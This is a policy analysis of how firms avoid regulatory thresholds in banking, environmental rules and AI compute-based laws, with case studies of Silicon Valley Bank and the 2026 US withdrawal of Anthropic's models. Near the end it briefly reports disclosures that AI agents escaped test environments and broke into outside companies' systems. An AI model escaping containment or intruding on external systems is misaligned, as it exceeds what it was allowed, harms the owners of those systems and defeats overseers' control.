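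Averages would also suit AI less well than banking. A thief needs only one chance to copy a dangerous model, so a regulator should care about a developer's most capable model and the day when the developer's security is weakest. The useful part of the idea is to stop developers from choosing when the measurement happens. For example, testers could make unannounced examinations of the models that a company uses internally.

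### Splitting cash deposits

Lawmakers can also punish avoidance directly. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which uses the reports to detect money laundering and tax evasion. Somebody with $27,000 could avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000 on different days. In 1986 Congress made it a crime, known as structuring, to break up a transaction to evade the report. The law applies even if the person earned the cash legally and owes no tax on it.

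Proving intent is the difficult part. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000 arrived with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report it. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the jury had not been required to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year, and prosecutors now need to show only that a person knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it.

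Banks help enforce the law against structuring by adding up each customer's cash transactions over the business day and sending the Treasury separate reports on patterns that look like structuring. But some people have innocent reasons for making frequent small deposits. Tax officials seized money from small businesses that dealt in cash, often without charging the owners, and in 2019 Congress limited such seizures to cases where the money came from crime or the owner was hiding one. It is unclear how much splitting the law prevents, because successful splitting leaves no report to count.

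Splitting manipulates only the measured number, since the amount of cash stays the same. A compute law could treat it the same way by adding related training runs together and making it an offence to divide one to escape the threshold. That would catch a developer that trains a model to 9 × 10^25 FLOP and has a subsidiary finish the training.

It would not catch a developer that stops at 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, because that developer has no hidden compute to add to the total. The case is like that of a person who has $9,700 and deposits all of it.

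### Harm below the line

Bunching doesn't measure the damage that exempt firms do, and most of those firms may be far below the threshold. A company with a float of $20 million doesn't have to do anything to stay below $75 million, so it doesn't appear in the bunching statistics.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, tried to measure the damage done by the exemption. Managers of exempt companies still report on their internal controls, but no auditor checks those reports. The exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but Ge and colleagues estimate that misreported controls cost $719 million over the same period. If they are right, the exemption did more harm than good, and widening it was a mistake.

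Iliev's finding that compliance lowered the value of small companies seems to conflict with this, but the two studies measured different things. Iliev looked at the whole of Section 404 when it was new, including the cost of setting up the assessments, while Ge and colleagues looked only at the auditor's check in later years. It is quite possible that the full set of duties was too expensive for small companies at first and that the auditor's check was worth paying for once the rest was in place.

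Avoidance also makes it harder to measure an audit's effect by comparing firms on either side of a threshold. The comparison assumes that the firms are otherwise similar, and bunching just below the threshold is a sign that they are not. If badly run firms try hardest to stay exempt, those just below the threshold will have weaker controls than those just above it, even if the audit achieves nothing.

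Bunching statistics can also miss avoidance. The largest banks cannot know their final scores in advance, because each score depends on what the other banks do. Those that cut back therefore aim for a safe margin below the step, so their scores spread out instead of clustering at 229.

Ge and colleagues could estimate the harm only because exempt companies still had to publish something about their controls. Banking regulators may give up some similar information. Banks with exposures above €200 billion currently publish their indicators even if they are too small for the surcharge, but *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026) reports that this reporting threshold could rise to €350 billion. If a law required nothing of AI developers below its threshold, they would have less paperwork, but the regulator could not find out whether the threshold was in the wrong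 place.

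## Statistical evidence from environmental thresholds

Researchers can measure pollution without relying on the farm, factory or city that reports it, a check that is rarely possible in finance. Satellite images and water samples can show whether a threshold made the air or water cleaner, as well as whether firms clustered below it.

### Hog farms below 2,500 head

Manure from large livestock farms pollutes rivers and drinking water when rain washes it off fields or storage lagoons overflow. In 2003 the EPA strengthened its rules for the largest farms. A farm with 2,500 or more full-grown hogs now had to apply for a permit and spread no more manure than its soil and crops could absorb. For some farms this meant renting land or paying to haul manure away. The threshold stayed at 2,500, so researchers could see what happened when the requirements above it became stricter.

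*Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) found that farms avoided the rules mainly by entering the industry just below the threshold. Their summary for the Department of Agriculture, *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (2012), reports that the distribution of farm sizes was smooth across the threshold before the new rules but had a sharp break there by 2007. About 8% of the farms near the threshold that might have faced the rules had stayed below it, and in some states up to 23% had.

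According to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012), the rate was 10.5% among new farms and 7.7% overall. A farmer who has not yet built barns can easily choose a smaller herd, while one with barns for 4,000 hogs loses money by leaving them half empty. An AI training run is similarly easy to resize before it starts.

Some of the bunching reflects standard barn sizes rather than avoidance. American hog barns commonly hold 1,200 animals, so a farm with two barns has 2,400 hogs regardless of the law. An early draft of the study, *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (2010), put avoidance between 4.6% and 7.6%, with the lower figure accounting for the standard barn size. States also apply the federal rules differently, so the study could not link the avoidance to any particular regulation.

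*Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) later linked records of Iowa's livestock farms to readings from pollution monitors downstream. Ammonia fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of the large hog farms, so the duties worked where they applied. But mid-sized farms multiplied, and the effect on overall water quality was not statistically different from zero. In a summary from Ohio State University, Chen attributes this to the many smaller farms that entered the industry and stayed below the cutoff. Avoidance may not have cancelled the whole gain, because some of those farms would have opened anyway and the estimate doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

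Farms would probably bunch below the threshold even if the rule measured runoff directly, but they could then stay in the lower tier only by polluting less. Because the rule counts hogs instead, two farms with 2,400 each can replace one with 4,800 and produce just as much manure, and neither needs a permit. Several AI models just below a compute threshold could replace a larger one in the same way. That would undo much of a rule's benefit for harms that add up across models, such as fraud, but not for a danger that only the larger model poses.

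### Cars made heavier

Avoidance can also add to the harm. Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as a car's weight rises. E2e's *Working Papers*, from a university energy research group, explains that such rules set easier targets for products that would struggle to comply. This can be fairer and spread the cost of compliance more efficiently, but it gives firms a reason to change the attribute that determines their target, in this case by making cars heavier.

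For example, the target might be 15 kilometres per litre for cars under 1,500 kg and 13 for all others. A car that weighs 1,480 kg and gets 13.5 kilometres per litre fails. Its maker could redesign the engine, or it could add 20 kg and pass. The added weight makes the car burn slightly more fuel and do more damage to anything it hits.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that Japanese cars became heavier in response to the rules. Their data covered ten years and two changes in the regulations, and they followed individual models through redesigns. In an earlier draft, they found that 10% of vehicles bunched at the weight steps, and estimated that the extra weight caused a loss of $1,500 for each affected car sold, or $700 million a year. The dollar figures differ between drafts and depend on the value placed on harm to other people. The bunching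 is more certain because it is visible in the weights.

This harm arises only when a rule uses a secondary measure. If Japan had set a single fuel-economy target for all cars, the rules would have given carmakers no reason to add weight.

An AI law could create a similar incentive if it imposed lighter duties on models with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that narrowly failed the stricter standard might publish its weights to qualify for the easier one. Nobody could recall the weights if the model turned out to be dangerous, so the public might be worse off than with no rule. By contrast, a developer that stops a training run early to stay below a compute threshold does not make its model more dangerous.

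### Blue-sky days in China

Chinese cities began publishing a daily air pollution index in 2000. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day", and the central government used the number of such days to judge local officials. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* describes a national award that required at least 80% of days to be blue-sky days from 2003, and 85% from 2007. At 80%, a city needed 292 blue-sky days in a 365-day year. A city with 291 could reach the threshold by changing one reading from 101 to 100.

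Weather alone would not make readings of 101 unusually rare. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) therefore tested daily readings from 2001 to 2010 for a break at the threshold. About half of the cities had such a break, produced by dubious reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale). The suspicious readings tended to occur on days when they were hardest to detect. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* also found a significant break in data from 37 large cities.

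A break alone doesn't prove that officials falsified readings, because they might have closed factories on borderline days. But pollution depends heavily on the weather, so it would be difficult to bring so many days to just under the threshold by cutting emissions. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were false, or about 208 days over the decade.

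Beijing appears to have gained more by changing where it measured. The city shut its two most polluted monitoring stations in 2006 and began monitoring beyond its outer suburbs in 2008. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that without these changes the city would have had about 71 fewer blue-sky days in 2010 alone. Even if every reading was accurate, the total misrepresented the air most residents breathed. A test for bunching could miss this, because cleaner sites lower the readings on all days, not just those near 100.

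China later automated its monitors, which made readings harder to alter, but private firms run the stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* finds that measured pollution drops around the time a city signs a contract with its assigned firm. The assignments were unrelated to the cities' characteristics, so the drop is unlikely to be the result of cleaner cities getting particular firms. The firms appear to have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat.

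The officials who benefited from a low particle reading also influenced how it was produced. A better proxy would not have solved this problem, because people breathe the particles in, so the measure was already close to the harm. A capability threshold has the same weakness if the developer runs the tests. Picking easy tests is like moving a monitor to the suburbs, and a regulator that only checked whether each score was correct would not notice.

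### Monitors that run one day in six

In some parts of the United States, monitors under the Clean Air Act sample the air only once every six days, on a fixed schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found from satellite data that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. The sampling day falls on a different day of the week each time, so lower weekend pollution cannot explain the pattern.

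The difference came from brief reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the city risked breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing or mining. Those industries may have been responsible, but this pattern does not show that any particular mill or mine timed its emissions.

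The schedule can make an area appear to comply when it does not. If pollution is 30 on the one day in six that is monitored and 36 on the other five, the true average is 35 but the monitors record 30. The area then passes a limit of 33.

Averaging, the remedy for banks' year-end cutbacks, would not help here because the average includes only the monitored days. The regulator would have to measure continuously or on unpredictable days, and investigate monitors that stop working. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents evidence that some shutdowns of pollution monitors are strategic.

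The monitors measure real pollution, but only on sampled days, which stand in for all the others. Predictable checks could therefore weaken even an AI rule that measured danger well. A developer that expected an inspection every March could tighten its security in February and relax it in April. Tests before release have a similar limitation if the developer can change the model's safeguards afterwards.

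### Plants that accept a limit

The Clean Air Act sorts plants into two tiers, and those in the upper tier are called "major sources". For most permits, a plant is a major source if its potential emissions reach 100 tons a year, though the threshold is lower in some areas with very polluted air. Major sources face tighter standards, must renew their permits more often and may have to pay for reductions elsewhere. A plant can stay in the lower tier by accepting a legal limit on how much it can emit.

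A plant's potential to emit is an engineering estimate based on its design, its pollution controls and any limits on its operating hours. For example, a generator that releases 0.02 tons an hour could emit about 175 tons if it ran all year. If its permit limits it to 4,500 hours a year, its potential falls to 90 tons and it counts as a minor source, known as a "synthetic minor".

To avoid duties, this plant has accepted a legally binding limit of 4,500 hours of operation, which an inspector can check. A bank that stops growing at $9.9 billion for the same reason has made no such commitment.

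Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, examined permits from 46,348 facilities in nine states and found substantial bunching below the thresholds. In their preliminary estimates, the smallest plant that chooses to be a major source has potential emissions of about 124 tons, which leaves a wide gap above the 100-ton threshold. Enforcement was also half a standard deviation greater for major sources. But plants near the threshold emitted only about a fifth of their potential, so a commitment to stay below it may change little in practice, because many could give up operating hours they never expected to use.

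Potential emissions can also fall for reasons unrelated to avoidance. In 2019 ExxonMobil amended a permit in Baton Rouge to remove equipment it had already shut down. The amendment lowered the plant's potential emissions on paper without reducing its actual emissions.

A limit is useful only if somebody checks the calculation behind it. In July 2026 the EPA proposed to let states decide whether to give the public notice of certain minor-source permits and 30 days to comment. Supporters want faster permits. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Minor New Source Review Program* (2026) objects that public comments help catch errors in emissions estimates and permit limits, and raises particular concern about synthetic minors. ABC News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026) reports that the change could make it harder for people to learn about proposed AI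 data centres. The EPA had not finalised the proposal by 6 October, according to Jones's *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (2026).

An AI developer could accept a similar limit in return for lighter duties, for instance by offering a model only to vetted biology laboratories. An inspector could check the customer list. However, the limit would not bind a thief who copied the model, so it could not replace the duty to protect the model against theft.

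### Whether a plant can leave the upper tier

A plant is a major source of hazardous air pollutants such as benzene if it could emit 10 tons a year of one pollutant or 25 tons of any combination. It must then meet strict standards based on the best-controlled plants in its industry. These standards often bring emissions below the threshold, so regulators had to decide whether a plant that complies should still count as a major source.

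Under the EPA's 1995 "once in, always in" policy, a plant that was in the upper tier at the first deadline for meeting a standard stayed there permanently. ALL4, an environmental consultancy, says the policy was meant to prevent "backsliding".

A plant that emits 40 tons might install the required equipment and cut its emissions to 4 tons. If it could then move to the lower tier, it might run the equipment less often and let emissions more than double, to 9 tons, without crossing the threshold. Keeping the plant in the upper tier permanently would prevent this, but it would also give the plant less reason to stop using the pollutant altogether, because doing so would bring no relief from the upper-tier duties.

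The policy has changed several times, as Harvard EELP's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources* records.

| Year | Decision | Could a plant leave the upper tier? |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | EPA guidance | No, after its first compliance deadline |
| 2018 | EPA withdraws the guidance | Yes, if it accepted an enforceable limit below the threshold |
| 2020 | EPA adopts the new policy as a rule | Yes, at any time |
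| 2024 | EPA amends the rule | Yes, but some plants that emitted any of seven persistent pollutants had to keep meeting the stricter standards |
| 2025 | Congress and the president cancel the 2024 amendment | Yes |

The EPA restored the text of the 2020 rule on 2 January 2026, so plants can again leave the upper tier by limiting their emissions. A court challenge to the 2020 rule was still undecided in February.

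The EPA estimated that the 2020 rule would add between 919 and 1,258 tons of hazardous pollutants a year. In the Federal Register (2026), it estimated that cancelling the 2024 amendment would save $65.5 million a year. These figures cannot show whether the change is worthwhile, because they describe different decisions and a ton of one pollutant can be far more harmful than a ton of another.

AI regulators will face the same choice if safeguards affect the measurement that decides a model's tier. A model might be able to help a novice make a pathogen until its developer adds filters that block requests for that help. If tests of the filtered model then moved it to the lower tier, the developer might no longer have to keep the filters. A regulator could prevent this by testing the model without them.

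This problem occurs even with a good proxy. Tons of benzene emitted are a more direct measure of harm than a count of hogs, but emissions fall below the threshold because the controls work. Training compute is a cruder measure of danger, but it stays the same whatever filters the developer adds, so a compute threshold would keep the model in the upper tier.

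## Case reports: a failed bank and a forced withdrawal of AI models

Counts of firms near a threshold can show how many deliberately stay below it, but not what a regulator does when a firm crosses it. Silicon Valley Bank's assets crossed a threshold in December 2020, and the bank failed in March 2023, before some of the most important duties that this triggered had taken effect. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, ten days after an executive order called for a voluntary scheme to examine such models before release.

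Neither case can show how well a different rule would work on average. The evidence of what went wrong is much better for the bank, because the Federal Reserve and two watchdogs published detailed accounts of its failure. Most of what outsiders know about the AI case comes from news reports and Anthropic itself.

### A bank that tripled in size

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that funded them. These customers raised large sums during the technology boom. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% for 19 banks of similar size.

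The bank put much of this money into long-term, fixed-rate securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% that December. About 94% of the deposits had no federal insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital.

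Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March. A later estimate put the loss to the federal deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

### The threshold moved as the bank reached it

After the financial crisis, American banks with $50 billion or more in assets had to meet tougher standards for capital, liquid assets and stress tests. Silicon Valley Bank had about $50 billion at the end of 2017, and its managers had started discussing the move to this upper tier with bank supervisors.

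In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. That July the Fed raised the threshold for supervision by its large-bank teams from $50 billion to $100 billion. Its October 2019 rule, in the Federal Register, replaced the single class of large banks with four categories. The inspector general found that the bank's managers made no plan to prepare for the tougher standards. The Fed estimated that the changes delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years.

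Until 2021 the bank stayed with a regional team, which supervised banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. Officials told the inspector general that they expected such teams to treat the larger and smaller banks in this range alike. The teams planned their work with a scoring model that the Fed had developed for banks below $10 billion. For 2020 the model recommended 3,920 hours of supervision, including only 50 on liquidity, which is a bank's ability to meet withdrawals. The team spent 6,872 hours, but this was fewer than in earlier years, when the bank was smaller.

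When the pandemic began, the Fed paused on-site examinations of regional banks and concentrated on those that lent to businesses such as hotels and restaurants. It judged Silicon Valley Bank a low risk and cancelled five examinations.

The regional team's usual measures also made the bank look safer than it was. One of them, the ratio of "core" deposits to total assets, counted the bank's large uninsured accounts as a stable source of funds. Oversight of the bank therefore had a coverage gap before it had a timing gap, because the bank was grouped with regional banks by size even though its customers could withdraw their money much faster than a typical regional bank's could.

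### Above the threshold without the duties

The bank's assets first passed $100 billion in December 2020, but the tougher standards depended on its average assets over four quarters, which did not pass $100 billion until June 2021. By then the bank had about $161 billion in assets. Using an average prevents the year-end cutbacks described in the section on financial thresholds, but it also delays a fast-growing firm's move to a higher tier.

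The handover between teams took longer. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank moved to the large-bank programme in February 2021, but the regional team kept working on the bank's annual ratings until July. In March 2021, the San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more staff to expand the team from about 8 people to 20. The inspector general found that the new team was not complete until August 2022, when the bank had $211 billion in assets.

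Supervisors could have started sooner, since everybody could see that the bank was about to cross the threshold. Some told the Fed's reviewers that senior officials did not want them to "pull forward" the large-bank standards before the bank was subject to them. Supervisors also had no guidance, because this was the first bank to move into the large-bank category since the tougher standards began. An AI regulator would also lack guidance for most of its early cases.

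The standards then had their own phase-in periods. The table, based on the Federal Reserve's account of its rules, compares the dates that applied with those that would have applied under the rules Congress and the Fed had replaced.

| Duty | Rules in force | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
| Stress tests by the bank itself | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
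| Minimum stock of liquid assets | Reduced version from October 2023 | Full version before the failure |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |
| Extra capital based on that test | October 2024 | 2020 |

The bank failed 27 months after its assets passed $100 billion, before the last three duties took effect. Phase-in periods give a firm time to adapt, but these were too long for a bank that could double in size within a year. If a law gave an AI developer two years to comply after one of its models crossed a threshold, that model would probably be obsolete before the duties began.

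### Thirty-one open findings

The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed's supervisors had something close to an enforcement pyramid. They could issue a "matter requiring attention", then a "matter requiring immediate attention", then reach an informal agreement to fix the problem, and then impose formal orders and fines. They never went beyond the second step.

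In November 2021 the new team issued six findings on liquidity and considered rating the bank's governance deficient. The team and senior staff decided they lacked enough support for that rating, partly because the regional team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. In May 2022 the team found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit. The bank received its first ratings under the large-bank system in August 2022, after a six-month extension. Its governance was rated deficient, the first downgrade of any kind since 2017, but its liquidity and capital still passed.

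A deficient rating normally leads to an informal agreement. Fed staff worked on one for more than seven months, and it was still a draft when the bank failed. They had scheduled a thorough review of the bank's exposure to interest rates for May 2023, two months after the failure. Other Fed staff had listed rising rates as a risk since late 2020. In a February 2023 briefing for the Fed's board, they used the bank as an example of a large firm with serious problems.

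The satisfactory rating from the lower tier made it harder for the new team to act. Something similar could happen in AI if evaluators presume a developer's next model is safe because the previous one was judged safe, and demand strong evidence before changing their minds.

One duty did start before the bank collapsed: from July 2022 it had to run its own liquidity stress tests, which it repeatedly failed. Managers took some steps to raise more funds but also switched to less cautious assumptions, which hid part of the shortfall. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational", although it broke the rule and they should have immediately demanded that the bank correct it.

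GAO attributes some of the delay to vague instructions. Examiners had to weigh ten factors before escalating, including the number of open findings, but the instructions set no number at which they had to act. Fed officials replied that more specific criteria would limit examiners' discretion when new risks appeared. This objection has some merit, because a fixed list might have missed such an unusual bank. But the supervisors had already found many of the problems, and discretion mostly let them wait for more evidence.

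American law requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. Silicon Valley Bank reported a capital ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022, well above the minimum, so the rule did not require them to act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked Congress to consider also requiring action based on other signs, such as interest rate risk or poor management. In a later report, GAO added that the Fed's lack of enforceable standards on corporate governance may also have delayed stronger action.

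### Thresholds or supervisors?

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review blames the bank's directors and managers first. The second and third causes it gives are that supervisors underestimated the bank's weaknesses and did not make it fix them quickly enough. The fourth is the change in the rules, together with pressure on supervisors to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (regreport.info, 2023) quotes the Fed's acknowledgement that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

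The figures support that caution. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about $14 billion short of the liquid assets it needed in February 2023. Customers tried to withdraw ten times that shortfall in two days. The earlier rules would also have counted some of its securities losses against its capital, but its capital ratio would still have been 10.4%.

A shorter phase-in would not have helped much with liquid assets either, because the tier's requirement was too weak. The bank already met the reduced requirement due in October 2023 throughout the year before it failed.

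The full requirement would have been more useful as a warning. The bank would have fallen short of it at the end of every month from March 2022 and would have had to publish its ratio each quarter, so managers might have raised money or sold securities in time. They might also have avoided the requirement, which applied to a bank of this size only because its foreign exposure was above $10 billion. The Fed concedes that the bank could have kept its exposure below that threshold to stay out of the stricter tier.

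Others think the rule change mattered little. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objects that the Fed blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and its own tightening of financial conditions. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports an argument that ordinary supervision, which covers every bank, was more likely to catch these problems than the extra standards for large banks.

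The dispute reopened in 2026, when the Fed hired the consulting firm Starling to re-examine the failure. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that Fed staff had conducted the first review quickly and with a limited scope. Several senators questioned the new reviewer's independence in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in June. They wrote that the firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the architect of the 2019 changes, and that Michelle Bowman, who hired it, had voted for those changes.

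Bowman (2026) presented the first results on 18 September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, the results attribute the failure to a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and the spread of decisions across too many people, not to deregulation. *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026) reports that Bowman thinks supervisors knew or should have known of the risks a year before the collapse.

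These findings add little new evidence so far. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes them as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bowman is already using the review to support restructuring the Fed's supervision. Both the Fed's 2023 account and Bowman's come from people with something at stake, since the Fed was judging its own staff and Bowman had voted for the rules that the first review criticised.

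The two explanations also overlap more than they appear to in the argument. The higher threshold kept the bank with a small regional team until it had more than $100 billion in assets, and the fear of applying stricter standards early kept the large-bank team from starting sooner. This explains why strict oversight began late, but not why supervisors did so little with the powers they had over a bank of any size. In their 2020 and 2021 examinations, for example, they noted weaknesses in how the bank handled interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on them until November 2022.

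Nobody can determine from one failure how much each cause contributed, as the Fed acknowledged in its review. Most banks of similar size survived under the lighter rules, so those rules alone were not enough to bring a bank down, but they may have contributed to the failure of a bank as exposed as this one. Signature Bank, which had also grown quickly and relied on uninsured deposits, failed two days later under a different federal regulator. That makes it harder to attribute the earlier failure entirely to the supervisors in San Francisco.

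### Ten days from a voluntary scheme to a forced withdrawal

The American government acted much faster on AI in June 2026. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

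On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. Anthropic now needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that same week. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* describes Fable 5 as a limited version of Mythos 5, which few people could use because of cybersecurity fears.

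The letter applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Presumably it could not reliably check each user's nationality. It complied the same day and said it disagreed with how the government had handled the matter.

In late June the government let Anthropic release models to specific trusted partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), and access returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. OpenAI avoided a similar confrontation over GPT-5.6 by limiting its initial release at the government's request.

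### Where the American acts fall on the pyramid

The voluntary framework and the request to OpenAI belong at the base of the enforcement pyramid, which is persuasion. The letter to Anthropic had much the same effect as suspending a licence, the fifth of Ayres and Braithwaite's six levels. The government issued no public warning or fine and brought no prosecution in between. After 12 June, any request to a developer carried an implied threat, because the government had shown that it could take a rival's best models off the market in an afternoon.

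But the pyramid ranks responses to misconduct, and the public accounts mention no rule that Anthropic broke. The government appears to have reacted to what the models could do. In that respect the letter resembles a requirement to get permission before releasing a dangerous model, except that it came after the release and applied to one company.

The government started strict and then relaxed, as the energy-efficiency officials in China did. The first relaxation was the release to trusted partners, an intermediate measure that the government could have started with if the danger was not too great.

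The choice of export control law made the intervention clumsy. That law depends on who receives a product, so the letter used nationality as a proxy for danger. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic could not. Anthropic cut off everyone, which denied access to American criminals but also to every legitimate customer.

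Outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawal was justified. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The case shows that the government can take a released model offline and that a leading developer will comply, but not that the models were too dangerous, that they became safer before they returned, or that the withdrawal prevented any harm.

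Keeping an order unpublished also weakens its effect on other developers, because they cannot learn from it what to avoid. A developer might worry that sharing a model early would give the government grounds to block it. The voluntary scheme would then depend on developers believing that refusing to share would be worse.

The bank's supervisors made nearly the opposite choices. They gathered detailed evidence, gave the bank a long time to respond and did not use their stronger powers. The two cases don't establish how quickly regulators should escalate, partly because nobody knows what would have happened if the government had left the AI models online. They do show that a regulator's legal powers are a poor predictor of how it will act.

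### The European Commission's graded powers

The European Commission has had more options since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The table lists these powers alongside the American acts.

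| Step | American acts in June 2026 | EU powers since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Voluntary access before release; request to limit GPT-5.6 | Questions and dialogue |
| Formal demands | None reported | Demand documents, test the model, require safeguards |
| Fines | None reported | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Partial restriction | Release to trusted partners only | Limits on availability in the EU |
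| Withdrawal | Licence requirement that took both models offline | Order to withdraw or recall a model |

The Commission therefore has the intermediate measures that the American response lacked, and the law sets them out in advance. But the Fed also had intermediate measures, and its supervisors were still drafting an informal agreement when the bank collapsed. The Commission has had its powers for four months, and having them does not yet show that it will use them promptly.

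Its first big test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). A formal investigation would therefore be a step up from questions, in line with the pyramid.

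Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. These lawyers say the escapes happened during research, so the duties on released models do not apply.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could reply that the agents reached real companies' systems. The developers can answer that they meant to run simulations and connected them to the internet by mistake. The exemption also covers only work done before a model goes on sale in the EU, so their argument is weaker for any model that was already on sale there when they tested it.

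If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not act under the AI Act until a model was released. If a developer tested a model in March and released it in June, the Commission could do nothing until June about an agent that escaped in April. If a developer kept its most capable model for internal research, the Commission might never be able to act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, by contrast, had general powers over the bank before it reached the upper tier.

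## AI laws that use compute and company size

Whether a regulator can act before a model's release depends on whom a law covers and when its duties begin. The EU, California and New York sort AI developers by training compute. California and New York also use company revenue, as would the federal rule that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June.

| Rule | Upper tier | Lower tier | When duties begin | Who can change the line |
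|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Other general-purpose models, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Since August 2025; notice may be due before training | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of such models with less revenue | Since January 2026; main report due at release | The legislature |
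| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | From January 2027; a filing is due before development | The legislature |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | None | Main report due at general release, then regular reports | An agency would review it yearly |

### Whom the rules cover

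The AI Act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, apply to general-purpose models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

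The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, so a provider can't leave the upper tier by adding filters. This avoids the problem that American regulators had with plants whose pollution controls brought them below the threshold.

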